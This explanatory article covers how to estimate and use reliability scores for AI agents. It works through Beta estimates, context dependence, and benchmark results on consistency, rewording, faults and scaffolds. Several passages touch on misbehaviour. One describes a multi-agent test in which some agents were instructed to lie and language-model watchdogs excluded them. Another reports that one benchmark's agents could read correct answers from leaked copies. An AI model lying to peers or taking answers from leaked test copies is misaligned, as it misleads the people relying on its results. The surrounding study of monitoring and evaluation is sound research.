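# Estimating the reliability of AI agents whose competence varies by task and context

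## What a reliability estimate is and what it assumes

An AI agent is a language model together with the software and tools that let it carry out tasks such as editing files, paying invoices or answering customers. The program around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the instructions, connects the tools, keeps the memory and calls the model repeatedly until the task ends. A provider usually offers the whole agent as one service. The orchestrator is the person or program that decides which agent, if any, gets a given task. Orchestrators can seldom look inside the agents they use, but they have records of past attempts. A reliability estimate is the probability, calculated from such a record, that the next attempt will succeed.

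Suppose an orchestrator must choose one of two agents to pay a supplier. Agent A has succeeded at 18 of its 20 earlier tasks, and agent B at both of its two. B has the higher success rate, 100 per cent against 90, but few people would be confident that B is more reliable. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) compares a similar pair of records, two successes in two attempts and 50 in 100, to show that records differ in how much uncertainty they leave as well as in their success rates.

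Each entry in these records is an outcome, the checked result of one attempt at one task, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure. This coding discards information. Griffiths's 2005 model, as Yu describes it, scored an agent separately on delivering a result, keeping to the budget, meeting the deadline and reaching the expected quality. With a single 0 or 1, somebody has to decide beforehand which of those shortfalls count as failure.

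Reliability is the probability that an agent succeeds on a task drawn from a specified set of tasks under specified conditions. The context of an attempt consists of the conditions that may affect success (the kind of task, its wording, the tools, and the model version). Many systems specify neither the tasks nor the conditions and keep a single score for each agent, an estimated success probability used for every task.

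### The Beta estimate

The standard way to compute such a score treats the agent's reliability as an unknown number θ between 0 and 1 and describes the orchestrator's beliefs about θ by a probability distribution. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) · (1−θ)^(b−1). If θ were known, a particular sequence of s successes and f failures would have probability θ^s · (1−θ)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and the product has the same form as the prior with larger exponents. So a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a+s, b+f) posterior, with mean

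(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

The numbers a and b work like imaginary successes and failures that the orchestrator adds to the record before observing any real ones. With a = b = 1, every value of θ is equally likely at the start. Jøsang and Ismail built their Beta Reputation System on this calculation in 2002, and *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) reviews a family of trust models that use it.

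For agent A the posterior is Beta(19, 3), with mean 19/22, or about 0.86. The 95% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the posterior probability, runs from 0.70 to 0.97. The same arithmetic for B, and for a hypothetical agent with A's success rate and ten times the evidence, gives:

| Record | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 of 20 | Beta(19, 3) | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
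| 2 of 2 | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| 180 of 200 | Beta(181, 21) | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

A now comes out slightly ahead. If the two posteriors are independent, the probability that A's θ exceeds B's is about 0.66. The prior also affects B's estimate considerably but hardly changes A's. If an orchestrator started from Beta(8, 2) because agents of this sort generally succeed about four times in five, it would estimate A at 0.87 and B at 0.83.

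### Exchangeability

The formula uses only the totals s and f, and ignores when each success came and which task produced it. This is legitimate if the outcomes are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the same successes and failures is equally probable given what the orchestrator knows. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves exactly as if someone had drawn one value of θ at the outset and then tossed a coin with that bias for each outcome. Exchangeability therefore justifies treating an agent as having a single reliability, and it has to cover the next attempt as well as the past ones.

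Suppose that, with the task labels restored, A's record shows sixteen file edits, all successful, and four payments, two of which failed. The totals are still 18 successes and 2 failures, and the Beta estimate is still 0.86. But the job at hand is a payment, and on payments alone A's posterior is Beta(3, 3), with mean 0.50 and an interval from 0.15 to 0.85. If B's two successes were both payments, B is now the better choice with probability 0.82, whereas the pooled records favoured A. The preference reverses because the orchestrator no longer treats file edits as evidence about payments.

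Outcomes can be exchangeable even when some tasks are harder than others. If tasks arrive at random from a fixed mix, and the orchestrator cannot tell the kinds apart before it assigns them, the outcomes are exchangeable and θ is the agent's average success rate over that mix. Exchangeability fails when the orchestrator can see a label that predicts success. It also fails when the mix of tasks changes, because the old average then describes work that the agent is no longer getting. These problems arise often with language-model agents, because their success rates shift with the task, its wording and the tools.

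The order of outcomes can matter too. If A's two failures were its two latest attempts, an orchestrator might suspect that the provider had altered the underlying model, and would be right to give the early successes less weight. The Beta estimate assumes that no such changes occur. Liu shows that it is a special case of a more general scheme, in which the estimator first predicts how θ may have changed since the last observation and then updates on the new one. In the Beta model, the prediction is always θₖ = θₖ₋₁. TRAVOS, a well-known trust model from this family, also assumes that agents' behaviour stays constant over time.

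Outcomes may also be correlated. An orchestrator learns much less about a new task from twenty attempts at the same two tasks than from twenty attempts at twenty different tasks, and one broken tool can make every attempt in an afternoon fail. The formula treats outcomes as independent, so the interval is too narrow when they are correlated.

The interval of 0.85 to 0.93 for the agent with 200 outcomes therefore reflects only the uncertainty from randomly sampling tasks from one unchanging pool. More outcomes from that pool will narrow the interval but won't make it more accurate for tasks from elsewhere, so an estimate from a long record can be precise but wrong for those tasks.

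### Trust in whom, to do what

Researchers studying trust between software agents understood that trust depends on the task long before those agents ran on language models. Yu writes the basic relation as "Alice trusts Bob to do X", and adds that Alice may trust Bob with her computer but not with her car, however good his intentions. In *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (2013), Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues make the same point by noting that nobody would let a mechanic perform heart surgery.

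Cerutti and colleagues also give an exact definition of trustworthiness, adapted from the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. It is a property of a trustee Y in relation to a potential partner X, concerning a task τ, for reaching a goal g of X's, in a context C, where C is the surrounding situation, excluding the task. If X is an orchestrator and Y is an agent, the definition covers everything that a single score leaves out. The goal should be listed separately from the task because the same piece of work can serve one purpose and fail another. For example, a code change good enough for a prototype may not be good enough for a bank's live system.

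The paper's main example is a sensor with a history of failures. An analyst could compute the sensor's trustworthiness from that history, but if he knows that the failures usually follow a sandstorm, the long-run success rate is a poor guide to a reading taken just after one. If instead the sensor is in enemy territory, where someone may be feeding it false data, he has no idea how far the history applies, and the paper's rule for combining the history with its applicability returns complete uncertainty.

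Many working models ignored this dependence on context, although it was well understood. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) classifies 25 models by the criteria of an earlier survey and marks 15 of them as not context dependent. That share is rough, because a second scheme in the same review, devised by Balke and colleagues, puts 12 of 26 models in the single-context group, and the two schemes disagree about several models. By either count, it was common to keep one number per agent.

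There were decent reasons to give each agent a single score. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir point out that in a single-context model the context is implicit in the environment. A marketplace such as eBay rates sellers on selling, so a context label would be the same on every record. Much of the field also worried more about dishonesty than incompetence. A trader's dishonesty plausibly carries over from one deal to the next in a way that skill does not, so a single score suits honesty better than competence.

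Data were also scarce. Liu cites a study of five months of eBay transactions in which 89.0 per cent of buyer–seller pairs had dealt with each other only once, and 98.9 per cent fewer than four times. Splitting such a record by type of task would leave almost no data in most categories. Cerutti and colleagues observe that keeping a separate rating for each context also makes trust difficult or even impossible to compute in a new context. Their solution assumes that some measure of similarity between contexts can be used to determine how much weight an old rating deserves in a new context, but they leave the derivation of that weight to future work.

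### The Beta estimate applied to language-model agents

The method has carried over to language models with little change. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies it to repeated negotiation between language-model agents. The model's only task is to count events in the public transcript, and ordinary code turns the counts into the mean of a Beta distribution with a uniform prior. A forgetting factor discounts older counts. The discounted evidence about any counterpart always totals less than ten full counts, so trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

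*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate version in RAPS, a scheme for groups of agents that pass work among themselves with no central orchestrator. Each agent's instructions specify what kind of message it can handle, and a matching step sends each new message to the agents whose specifications fit it best. RAPS adds what the paper calls a Bayesian reputation overlay, in which every agent keeps its own Beta rating of every peer it deals with, starting from Beta(1, 1).

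An agent rates a peer using a series of verdicts on the peer's replies. Each time the peer replies to work the agent has passed to it, the agent's "watchdog", itself a language model, reads the reply and returns 1 if it finds misbehaviour, such as a factual error or a misused tool, and 0 if the reply looks useful and consistent. The mean of the rating therefore estimates the probability of misbehaviour. The agent can also ask other agents for their ratings of the same peer and add them in at reduced weight. It then sends work only to peers whose expected misbehaviour is below 0.7. This threshold is lenient, since a peer still gets work if the watchdog finds misbehaviour in six out of ten replies.

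Old evidence fades at each update. With x for the misbehaviour count, y for the good count and v for the new verdict, the rule is

x ← 0.9x + v,  y ← 0.9y + (1 − v).

A verdict loses about half its weight after seven further updates, and the first-hand total x + y levels off at 10 however long the two agents work together. A peer rated at 10 per cent misbehaviour therefore has a 95% interval from almost zero to about 34 per cent, whether the rating follows fifty replies or a thousand. Discounting helps the rating adapt, but only up to a point. On first-hand evidence alone, two bad verdicts in a row are enough to exclude a newcomer, while it takes twelve to exclude a peer with a long clean record. An agent judges only the peers it has sent work to, so once it excludes a peer, it stops making the verdicts that might have rehabilitated that peer.

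Li and colleagues tested the overlay on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, after instructing some of the agents to lie. When three of the five agents were liars, RAPS answered 83.0 per cent of the questions correctly with the overlay and 33.3 per cent without it. With no liars, it answered 88.2 per cent correctly with the overlay and 86.9 per cent without it, a difference of two questions. So the overlay is very good at isolating an agent that always misbehaves, which is the case where one number per peer ought to work. The experiment has little bearing on agents whose reliability varies by subject, such as one that is good at algebra but very poor at law.

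The design has several problems for that agent. The rating is labelled by judge and peer but not by kind of task. RAPS also lets agents rewrite their own instructions as messages come in, so one record may span several versions of nominally the same agent. The verdicts are a language model's opinions, not the checked results that outcomes in the strict sense require. In these tests the watchdogs also ran on the same underlying model as the agents they judged, so a mistake that model tends to make could easily get past both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour and tasks may drift, and give this as their reason for discounting older outcomes. But discounting only addresses change over time, so if payments and file edits alternate all day, a rating that favours the last ten outcomes still averages over both.

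Agent i succeeds in context c with some probability θ(i, c). Using a single score for each agent assumes that θ(i, c) is the same number θ(i) in every context, or at least that the differences are too small to change which agent the orchestrator should pick. The questions are whether this assumption holds and, if it doesn't, what should replace the single score when most combinations of agent and context will have few or no outcomes.

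## How much an agent's success varies with task, wording and tools

The success probability θ(i, c) can differ between contexts for several reasons, and an orchestrator can see only some of them before it delegates. Suppose agent A fails to pay an invoice. The invoice may be unusually complex, or the request may use a phrasing that A handles badly. The payment tool may have started returning dates in a new format, or may have timed out. A may also have failed by chance, and would have succeeded on a second run with the same invoice.

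The orchestrator can read the task and its wording beforehand, and can change the wording. It can inspect the tool interface if it supplies the tools itself, but often can't if the provider supplies them. It can't foresee a particular timeout, though it may know that a tool has been failing all morning. It can't predict which of several identical runs will succeed, because it can't observe any difference between them beforehand. If A succeeds on this invoice in four runs out of five, the best forecast anyone can give for a single run is an 80 per cent chance of success.

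### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the effects of wording, tool format, faults and repetition separately. The team, based at Princeton, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026 and including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used two benchmarks:

- GAIA consists of general questions that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The team used 165 of them, and an answer counts as a success if it matches the correct one.
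- τ-bench gives the agent the job of an airline's customer-service representative, who talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

Each model ran in one scaffold per benchmark. The protocol called for five runs of every task under unchanged conditions, and for further runs with reworded instructions, altered tool formats and injected faults. The team set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

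Rabanser and colleagues use the word "reliability" for something other than the probability of success. Their overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which concerns the agent's stated confidence. The success rate isn't one of the components, so an agent that usually fails can still score well. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.70 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, while succeeding in only 20.5 per cent of its attempts. (HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, is the group's platform for testing agents.)

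For some agents, success rates depended heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3 per cent of its attempts at the airline tasks and 33.2 per cent of its attempts at GAIA questions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5 and 62.8 per cent respectively, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for that model, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did almost equally well on both, with 80.8 and 79.2 per cent. An orchestrator therefore couldn't correct for the difference between the benchmarks by subtracting the same number of points from every agent's success rate. Each benchmark also mixes many skills, and on another benchmark, AppWorld, which agent does best varies by skill.

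### Identical runs

To measure how much results vary when nothing changes, Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed, and there are T tasks, then

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes in five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. According to Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in an earlier preprint gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the older published values are too low.

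On GAIA, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60. With five runs per question, a score of 0.60 means between 42 and 63 per cent of the questions produced both successes and failures, depending on how evenly the results split. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 0.829 on the airline tasks. That score and the success rate of 79.5 per cent fit three runs per task better than the five in the protocol. They correspond to 62 successes in 78 attempts, with mixed results on five of the 26 tasks.

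Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness. Rounding errors in the model's calculations, for example, can depend on how many other requests the provider's servers are handling. Rabanser and colleagues note that agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best success rate, in which case the study's results would overstate how consistent those agents are.

Outcome consistency (C) can also be used to separate variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. If A is the overall success rate, a single outcome has variance A(1 − A). This is the sum of the variance of the success rates pₜ across tasks and the average within-task variance, pₜ(1 − pₜ). The second term equals (1 − C)/4. With n runs per task, the estimate of that term is too small on average, and multiplying it by n/(n − 1) corrects this. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the total variance is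 0.234 and the corrected within-task part is 0.125, or about 54 per cent of the total. So about half the variance would remain even if the orchestrator knew the agent's exact success rate on every question. On the airline tasks, assuming three runs, the within-task share is about 39 per cent. The rest is variation between tasks, which a more detailed record could help to predict.

Comparing outcome consistency between agents can be misleading if their success rates differ. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9 per cent of GAIA questions correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any agent in the study, because it failed on most questions every time. Outcome consistency can never be lower than (2A − 1)², where A is the success rate. This minimum is 0.55 at Haiku's success rate and 0.07 at GPT-5.5's. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent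 as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of reaching a solution. That may be true, but the effect of success rate on consistency probably accounts for some of the difference.

Two other measures describe repeated runs in terms of what an orchestrator might need. Pass^k is the probability that all of k runs at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. For independent runs,

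pass^k = average of pₜᵏ,  pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pₜ)ᵏ.

Both equal the ordinary success rate when k = 1. Imagine one agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task, and another that always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always fails on the others:

| | Success rate | Pass^5 | Pass@5 | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on every task | 80% | 33% | 99.97% | 0.36 |
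| 100% on four tasks in five, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

A single score can't distinguish these agents. The first is more useful if the orchestrator can easily check the results and try again. If the orchestrator can learn which tasks not to give the agent, or if a failed attempt does damage, such as by sending a payment to the wrong account, the second is more useful. All 15 agents in the Princeton study had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k, so a benchmark that reports only pass@k will make an agent look much more dependable than it is in a single attempt.

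### Wording, tool formats and faults

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate under each kind of changed condition by its ordinary success rate, and cap the result at 1. If rewording cuts an agent's success rate from 80 to 60 per cent, its ratio is 0.75. The cap hides any improvement. The ratio can also hide changes on individual tasks, since an agent that starts passing ten tasks but starts failing ten others scores 1.

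GPT-4o wrote five reworded versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with abbreviations, fragments and small typos. The rewordings were meant to keep the task's meaning, but one of the study's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and a rewording of it names both France and Paris, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. The automatic filter removed only formatting debris and very short texts. Some of the measured sensitivity to wording may therefore come from rewordings that made the task easier or harder.

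The format changes renamed a tool's "flight_number" field to "flightNumber", rewrote a departure time of 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM, and wrapped the tool's whole answer in an extra layer of data. On GAIA, the test also altered the text of the question, for instance by changing capital letters and adding polite phrases, so its results there don't show the effect of the tool changes alone.

The table gives the GAIA results for seven of the models, taken from Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its *Provider* page for Google. The last three columns are robustness ratios.

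| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Rewording | Format changes | Faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
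| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Rewording had the largest effect on most of these models, though the size of the effect varied widely between them. Across all 15 agents, the rewording ratio on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio of 0.69 means its success rate fell from 46.7 to about 32 per cent, much more than chance variation between runs would produce over 165 questions.

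Rewording mattered less on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5 did no worse, and GPT-5.2's ratio was 0.872, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That ratio fits a drop from 47 successes in 78 attempts to 41, which could easily be chance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's booking system leaves few ways to act on a misread request, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search. If so, an orchestrator should worry most about wording when the task is open-ended.

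Format changes did little harm, with ratios between 0.91 and 1.00 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they didn't test larger disruptions, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

Most agents also scored close to 1 under injected faults, but the test was mild. The testing program introduced a fault into 20 per cent of tool calls, mainly timeouts, server errors and refusals for making too many requests. In the published pseudocode, however, it then retries the call up to three times, with recovery probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Only about 10 per cent of faults survive all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent receives a lasting fault in about 2 per cent of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would meet at least one about 19 per cent of the time. The near-perfect ratios therefore show that most agents cope with occasional faults and slow tools, but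 they are little evidence of how agents would handle a tool that fails on every fifth call. Even so, GPT-5.2's success rate on GAIA fell by more than a third.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought only small improvements in their overall reliability score. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable by this measure than their predecessors. The gains were small partly because fault and format ratios close to 1 have little room to rise, and because outcome consistency tends to dip as a model moves from nearly always failing to succeeding about half the time. Success rates rose a great deal over the same period, but this hasn't reliably brought steadier behaviour.

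### Changing the scaffold while the model stays the same

The Princeton study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so it couldn't measure how much the scaffold contributes. The study acknowledges that other scaffolds could produce quite different results, and its own GAIA scaffold shows how. Princeton HAL reports that an audit found agents could get the correct answers from the task's own directory and from websites that host copies of the benchmark, while a missing software component made every task with a particular type of spreadsheet fail. The team fixed these problems for the final version of the paper.

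*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small controlled test of four scaffold settings, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on 15 tasks from the retail branch of τ-bench. The simulated customer stayed the same throughout, and only the scaffold setting changed. The settings were the model's built-in method for calling tools, a plain text format for actions ("act"), the same format with written reasoning before each action ("react"), and a version with worked examples ("few-shot").

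Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. All three models did worst with react. The worked examples suited Sonnet but not Haiku and widened the gap between them from one task to three. Each combination had only one run per task, so a difference of one task means very little. Even the difference of four deserves some caution, because it is the largest in the grid.

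Larger samples exist, but they don't come from controlled experiments. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses public results on a 500-bug version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Among models that appear with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the bugs. When a team submitted the same scaffold and model more than once, the median gap between its best and worst results was 5.4 points.

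Different teams built these scaffolds at different times and with different budgets, so the gaps reflect more than design. A scaffold may also change while keeping its name. Three submissions of one scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 bugs. The same analysis also fits an additive model, in which each scaffold adds a fixed number of points whichever language model it uses. This accounts for 98.9 per cent of the variance, but the additive model has 16 free parameters for only 20 data points, so a close fit was almost inevitable. The fit is therefore weak evidence that an orchestrator could learn a scaffold's effect once and apply it to every language model.

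Stronger models might depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives some support for this on coding tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent across scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent.

Results on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code, suggest that a model's success can depend heavily on its scaffold. Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists that model's score as 77.8 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists 42.2 and 33.3 per cent with two other scaffolds. Other settings may have differed between these runs, but the gap is very large. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a test on ten scenarios, the same model did 20.5 per cent better in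 Anthropic's framework than in the benchmark's own. *AgencyBench* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model to work well with its own tools.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) helps to explain the CORE-Bench gap. Opus 4.5 fell back on reading images in 3 per cent of cases with Claude Code, but in 62 per cent with a scaffold called CORE-Agent. The study attributes most of CORE-Agent's lower success rate to failures of such fallback methods.

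Two scaffolds can also have similar success rates but succeed on different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on 300 software bugs. The best scaffold solved 147, while the five together solved 184. The paper treats the other 37 as bugs that a better scaffold could let the model fix. Some of those 37 were probably solved by luck, because five attempts with a single scaffold (pass@5) would also solve more bugs than one attempt.

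The choice of scaffold can change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) ranked the same models on the same tasks under different scaffolds and measured how closely the rankings agreed. On CORE-Bench Hard, agreement was 0.852 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. An orchestrator that picks the top model from a leaderboard and runs it in a different scaffold may therefore not get the best agent for the task.

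## What a single score measures when success varies

Suppose agent A's true success rates are 0.95 on file edits and 0.40 on payments, and four in five of the tasks in its record are edits. As the record grows, the imaginary outcomes a and b in the Beta estimate matter less and less, and the estimate approaches the plain success rate s/n, where n = s + f is the number of outcomes. That rate is an average over the kinds of task, weighted by how often each kind appears in the record. If wₖ is the long-run share of tasks of kind k, and θₖ is the agent's success rate on them, then

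(a + s) / (a + b + n) → Σₖ wₖθₖ.

For A the limit is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84.

The weights come from the record, not the agent. If A moves to a job where only one task in five is an edit, it will succeed 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 51% of the time, although A hasn't changed. In the old mix, 500 outcomes would typically include 420 successes, which gives a 95% interval of about 81% to 87%. That interval describes A's success rate in the old mix well, but it is far from the 51% expected in the new job.

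### From the score to a decision

An orchestrator usually wants the score in order to decide whether to delegate. Let a success be worth G and a failure cost L, and let the alternative, such as leaving the task to a person, be worth 0. Delegating a task with success probability p is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 4, which might be reasonable when a failed payment takes hours to undo, the threshold for delegating is a success probability of 0.8. A's score of 0.84 is above the threshold, so an orchestrator that relies on the score delegates every task to A.

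| Tasks delegated to A | Success rate | Average value per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits | 0.95 | +0.75 |
| Payments | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| Everything, 80% edits | 0.84 | +0.20 |
| Everything, 20% edits | 0.51 | −1.45 |

The orchestrator loses 2.0 on every payment it delegates. In the original mix, gains from the edits cover these losses, so the policy looks profitable and may continue for a long time. But an orchestrator that delegated only the edits would earn 0.60 per incoming task instead of 0.20. Relying on a single score therefore reduces earnings even when the mix never changes, provided the orchestrator could have told edits from payments beforehand.

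The orchestrator can also make the opposite mistake. If half of A's record were payments, A's score would be about 0.68, and the orchestrator would delegate nothing and give up 0.75 on every edit.

Variation in success rates doesn't affect the decision to delegate if all the rates fall on the same side of the threshold. If the loss from a failure were only 0.5, the threshold would be one third, and it would be right to delegate both edits and payments to A. So whether a single score is good enough depends on the stakes as well as on how much the agent's success rate varies.

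### Rankings that depend on the mix

Suppose agent B succeeds on 75 per cent of edits and 70 per cent of payments. If edits make up 80 per cent of the work and payments the rest, A scores 0.84 and B 0.74. If edits make up 20 per cent, A scores 0.51 and B 0.71. The agents tie when edits make up 60 per cent, and A leads above that share. A leaderboard based on either mix would rank the agents correctly for that mix but in the wrong order for the other.

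Scores can also mislead when one agent is better at every kind of task, if the agents' records come from different mixes of tasks. If agent C succeeds on 97 per cent of edits and 50 per cent of payments, it beats A on both. But if 80 per cent of C's past tasks were payments, its score is only 0.59, well below A's 0.84. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It is a real danger for agents because a sensible orchestrator gives its hardest tasks to the agents it considers strongest, which lowers their scores.

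### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks, as in the Princeton protocol, give 130 outcomes per agent. Because runs of the same task are correlated, these provide less information than 130 independent outcomes would.

To see how many they are worth, suppose each outcome has variance v and any two outcomes on the same task have correlation ρ. With m runs of a task, the variance of the number of successes is mv + m(m − 1)ρv, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. Dividing the number of outcomes by this factor gives the effective sample size:

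n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between tasks, which was roughly 0.6 for GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. Assuming ρ = 0.6 and five runs per task, 130 outcomes provide as much information as 130/3.4, or about 38, independent outcomes.

If an agent succeeds in 104 of the 130 runs, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.86. With an effective sample of 38, the interval is about 0.65 to 0.90, which leaves it quite unclear whether the agent is above a threshold of 0.8. Running the same 26 tasks more times hardly helps, because their effective sample size can't exceed 26/0.6, or about 43. Running 130 different tasks once each would give an effective sample of 130. This applies when the orchestrator has to predict success on new tasks of the same sort. If it will only ever assign those 26 tasks, repeated runs of them are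 the evidence it needs.

A similar problem arises when benchmark tasks share a template. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios from 74 templates. They calculated their main confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole templates rather than individual scenarios, so that near-duplicates wouldn't make the results look more certain than they were.

### Predicting a run of successes

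Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the other half. Its single score is 0.8. An orchestrator wants to give it one of these tasks, chosen at random, to repeat every month for eight months. The score suggests that the chance of eight successes is 0.8⁸, or 0.17. The actual chance is pass^8:

0.5 × 1⁸ + 0.5 × 0.6⁸ = 0.51.

Using the score underestimates the chance threefold because it assumes that each month's task is drawn separately from the mix, but the agent faces the same task every month. The estimate of 0.17 would be correct if the eight tasks were separate random draws.

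The single score overstates how often retries succeed. It implies that the agent will fail three times in a row on 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of tasks. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4³, or 3.2 per cent, because in this example all the failures come from the harder half of the tasks. After one failure, the chance that a retry succeeds is therefore 0.6, not 0.8.

### How the orchestrator's choices shape the record

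An agent's record contains only the tasks that somebody gave it. If kind k makes up a share mₖ of incoming work and the orchestrator delegates a fraction dₖ of it to the agent, the mix in the record is

wₖ = mₖdₖ / Σⱼ mⱼdⱼ.

Suppose an orchestrator notices A's trouble with payments after 500 tasks and sends it only edits from then on. After another 500 tasks, A will have about 895 successes in 1,000, and its score will have risen from 0.84 to 0.90 even though A has not improved. A second orchestrator that sees only the score will be more willing to give A payments, although the score rose only because the first orchestrator stopped doing so.

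The orchestrator learns nothing about an agent from tasks it doesn't give that agent, as with the peers that RAPS excludes. Chu and Huang built this limit into many of their scenarios, in which a language model must decide how far to rely on an imperfect partner over three successive jobs. In one, the model can pay for a backup that guarantees the job, but then it never finds out whether the partner would have succeeded.

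In 15 of the scenarios, the best first move costs slightly more at the time but produces feedback that improves later decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in all 15, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving in 14. In seven matched scenarios that offered the same kind of information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought it every time. It seems to have overlooked that ordinary delegation also provides evidence. An orchestrator with this habit will save a little on each job but collect less of the evidence it needs for later decisions.

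### The case for a single score

The best argument for keeping one score is that it uses every outcome. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of task, an average success rate of 0.8, and only 20 outcomes, two of each kind. The measured success rate for each kind can then only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The single score ignores real differences between the kinds but has much less random error. Measured by average squared error across the ten kinds, it is more accurate unless the true success rates have a standard deviation above about 0.22, which is a lot of variation, as much as A has in its original mix. With 200 outcomes, the break-even point falls to about 0.08, so the argument is much weaker.

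A single score is also the best available forecast in the exchangeable case, where the mix of tasks is stable and the orchestrator can't distinguish the kinds of task. Even when it can, the average may be useful for estimating, for example, how many failures a support team will have to handle next month.

Lastly, agents may differ mainly in general ability. If one agent beats another by ten points on every kind of task, it will score higher on any mix of tasks they both face, and separate records for each kind of task would only add noise to the comparison. How often this happens depends on how strongly agents' skills correlate across tasks. But general ability is more useful for choosing between agents than for deciding whether to delegate at all. The agent that is best at everything may still succeed on only 60 per cent of payments, which isn't enough when a failure costs four times what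 a success earns.

### Operational profiles

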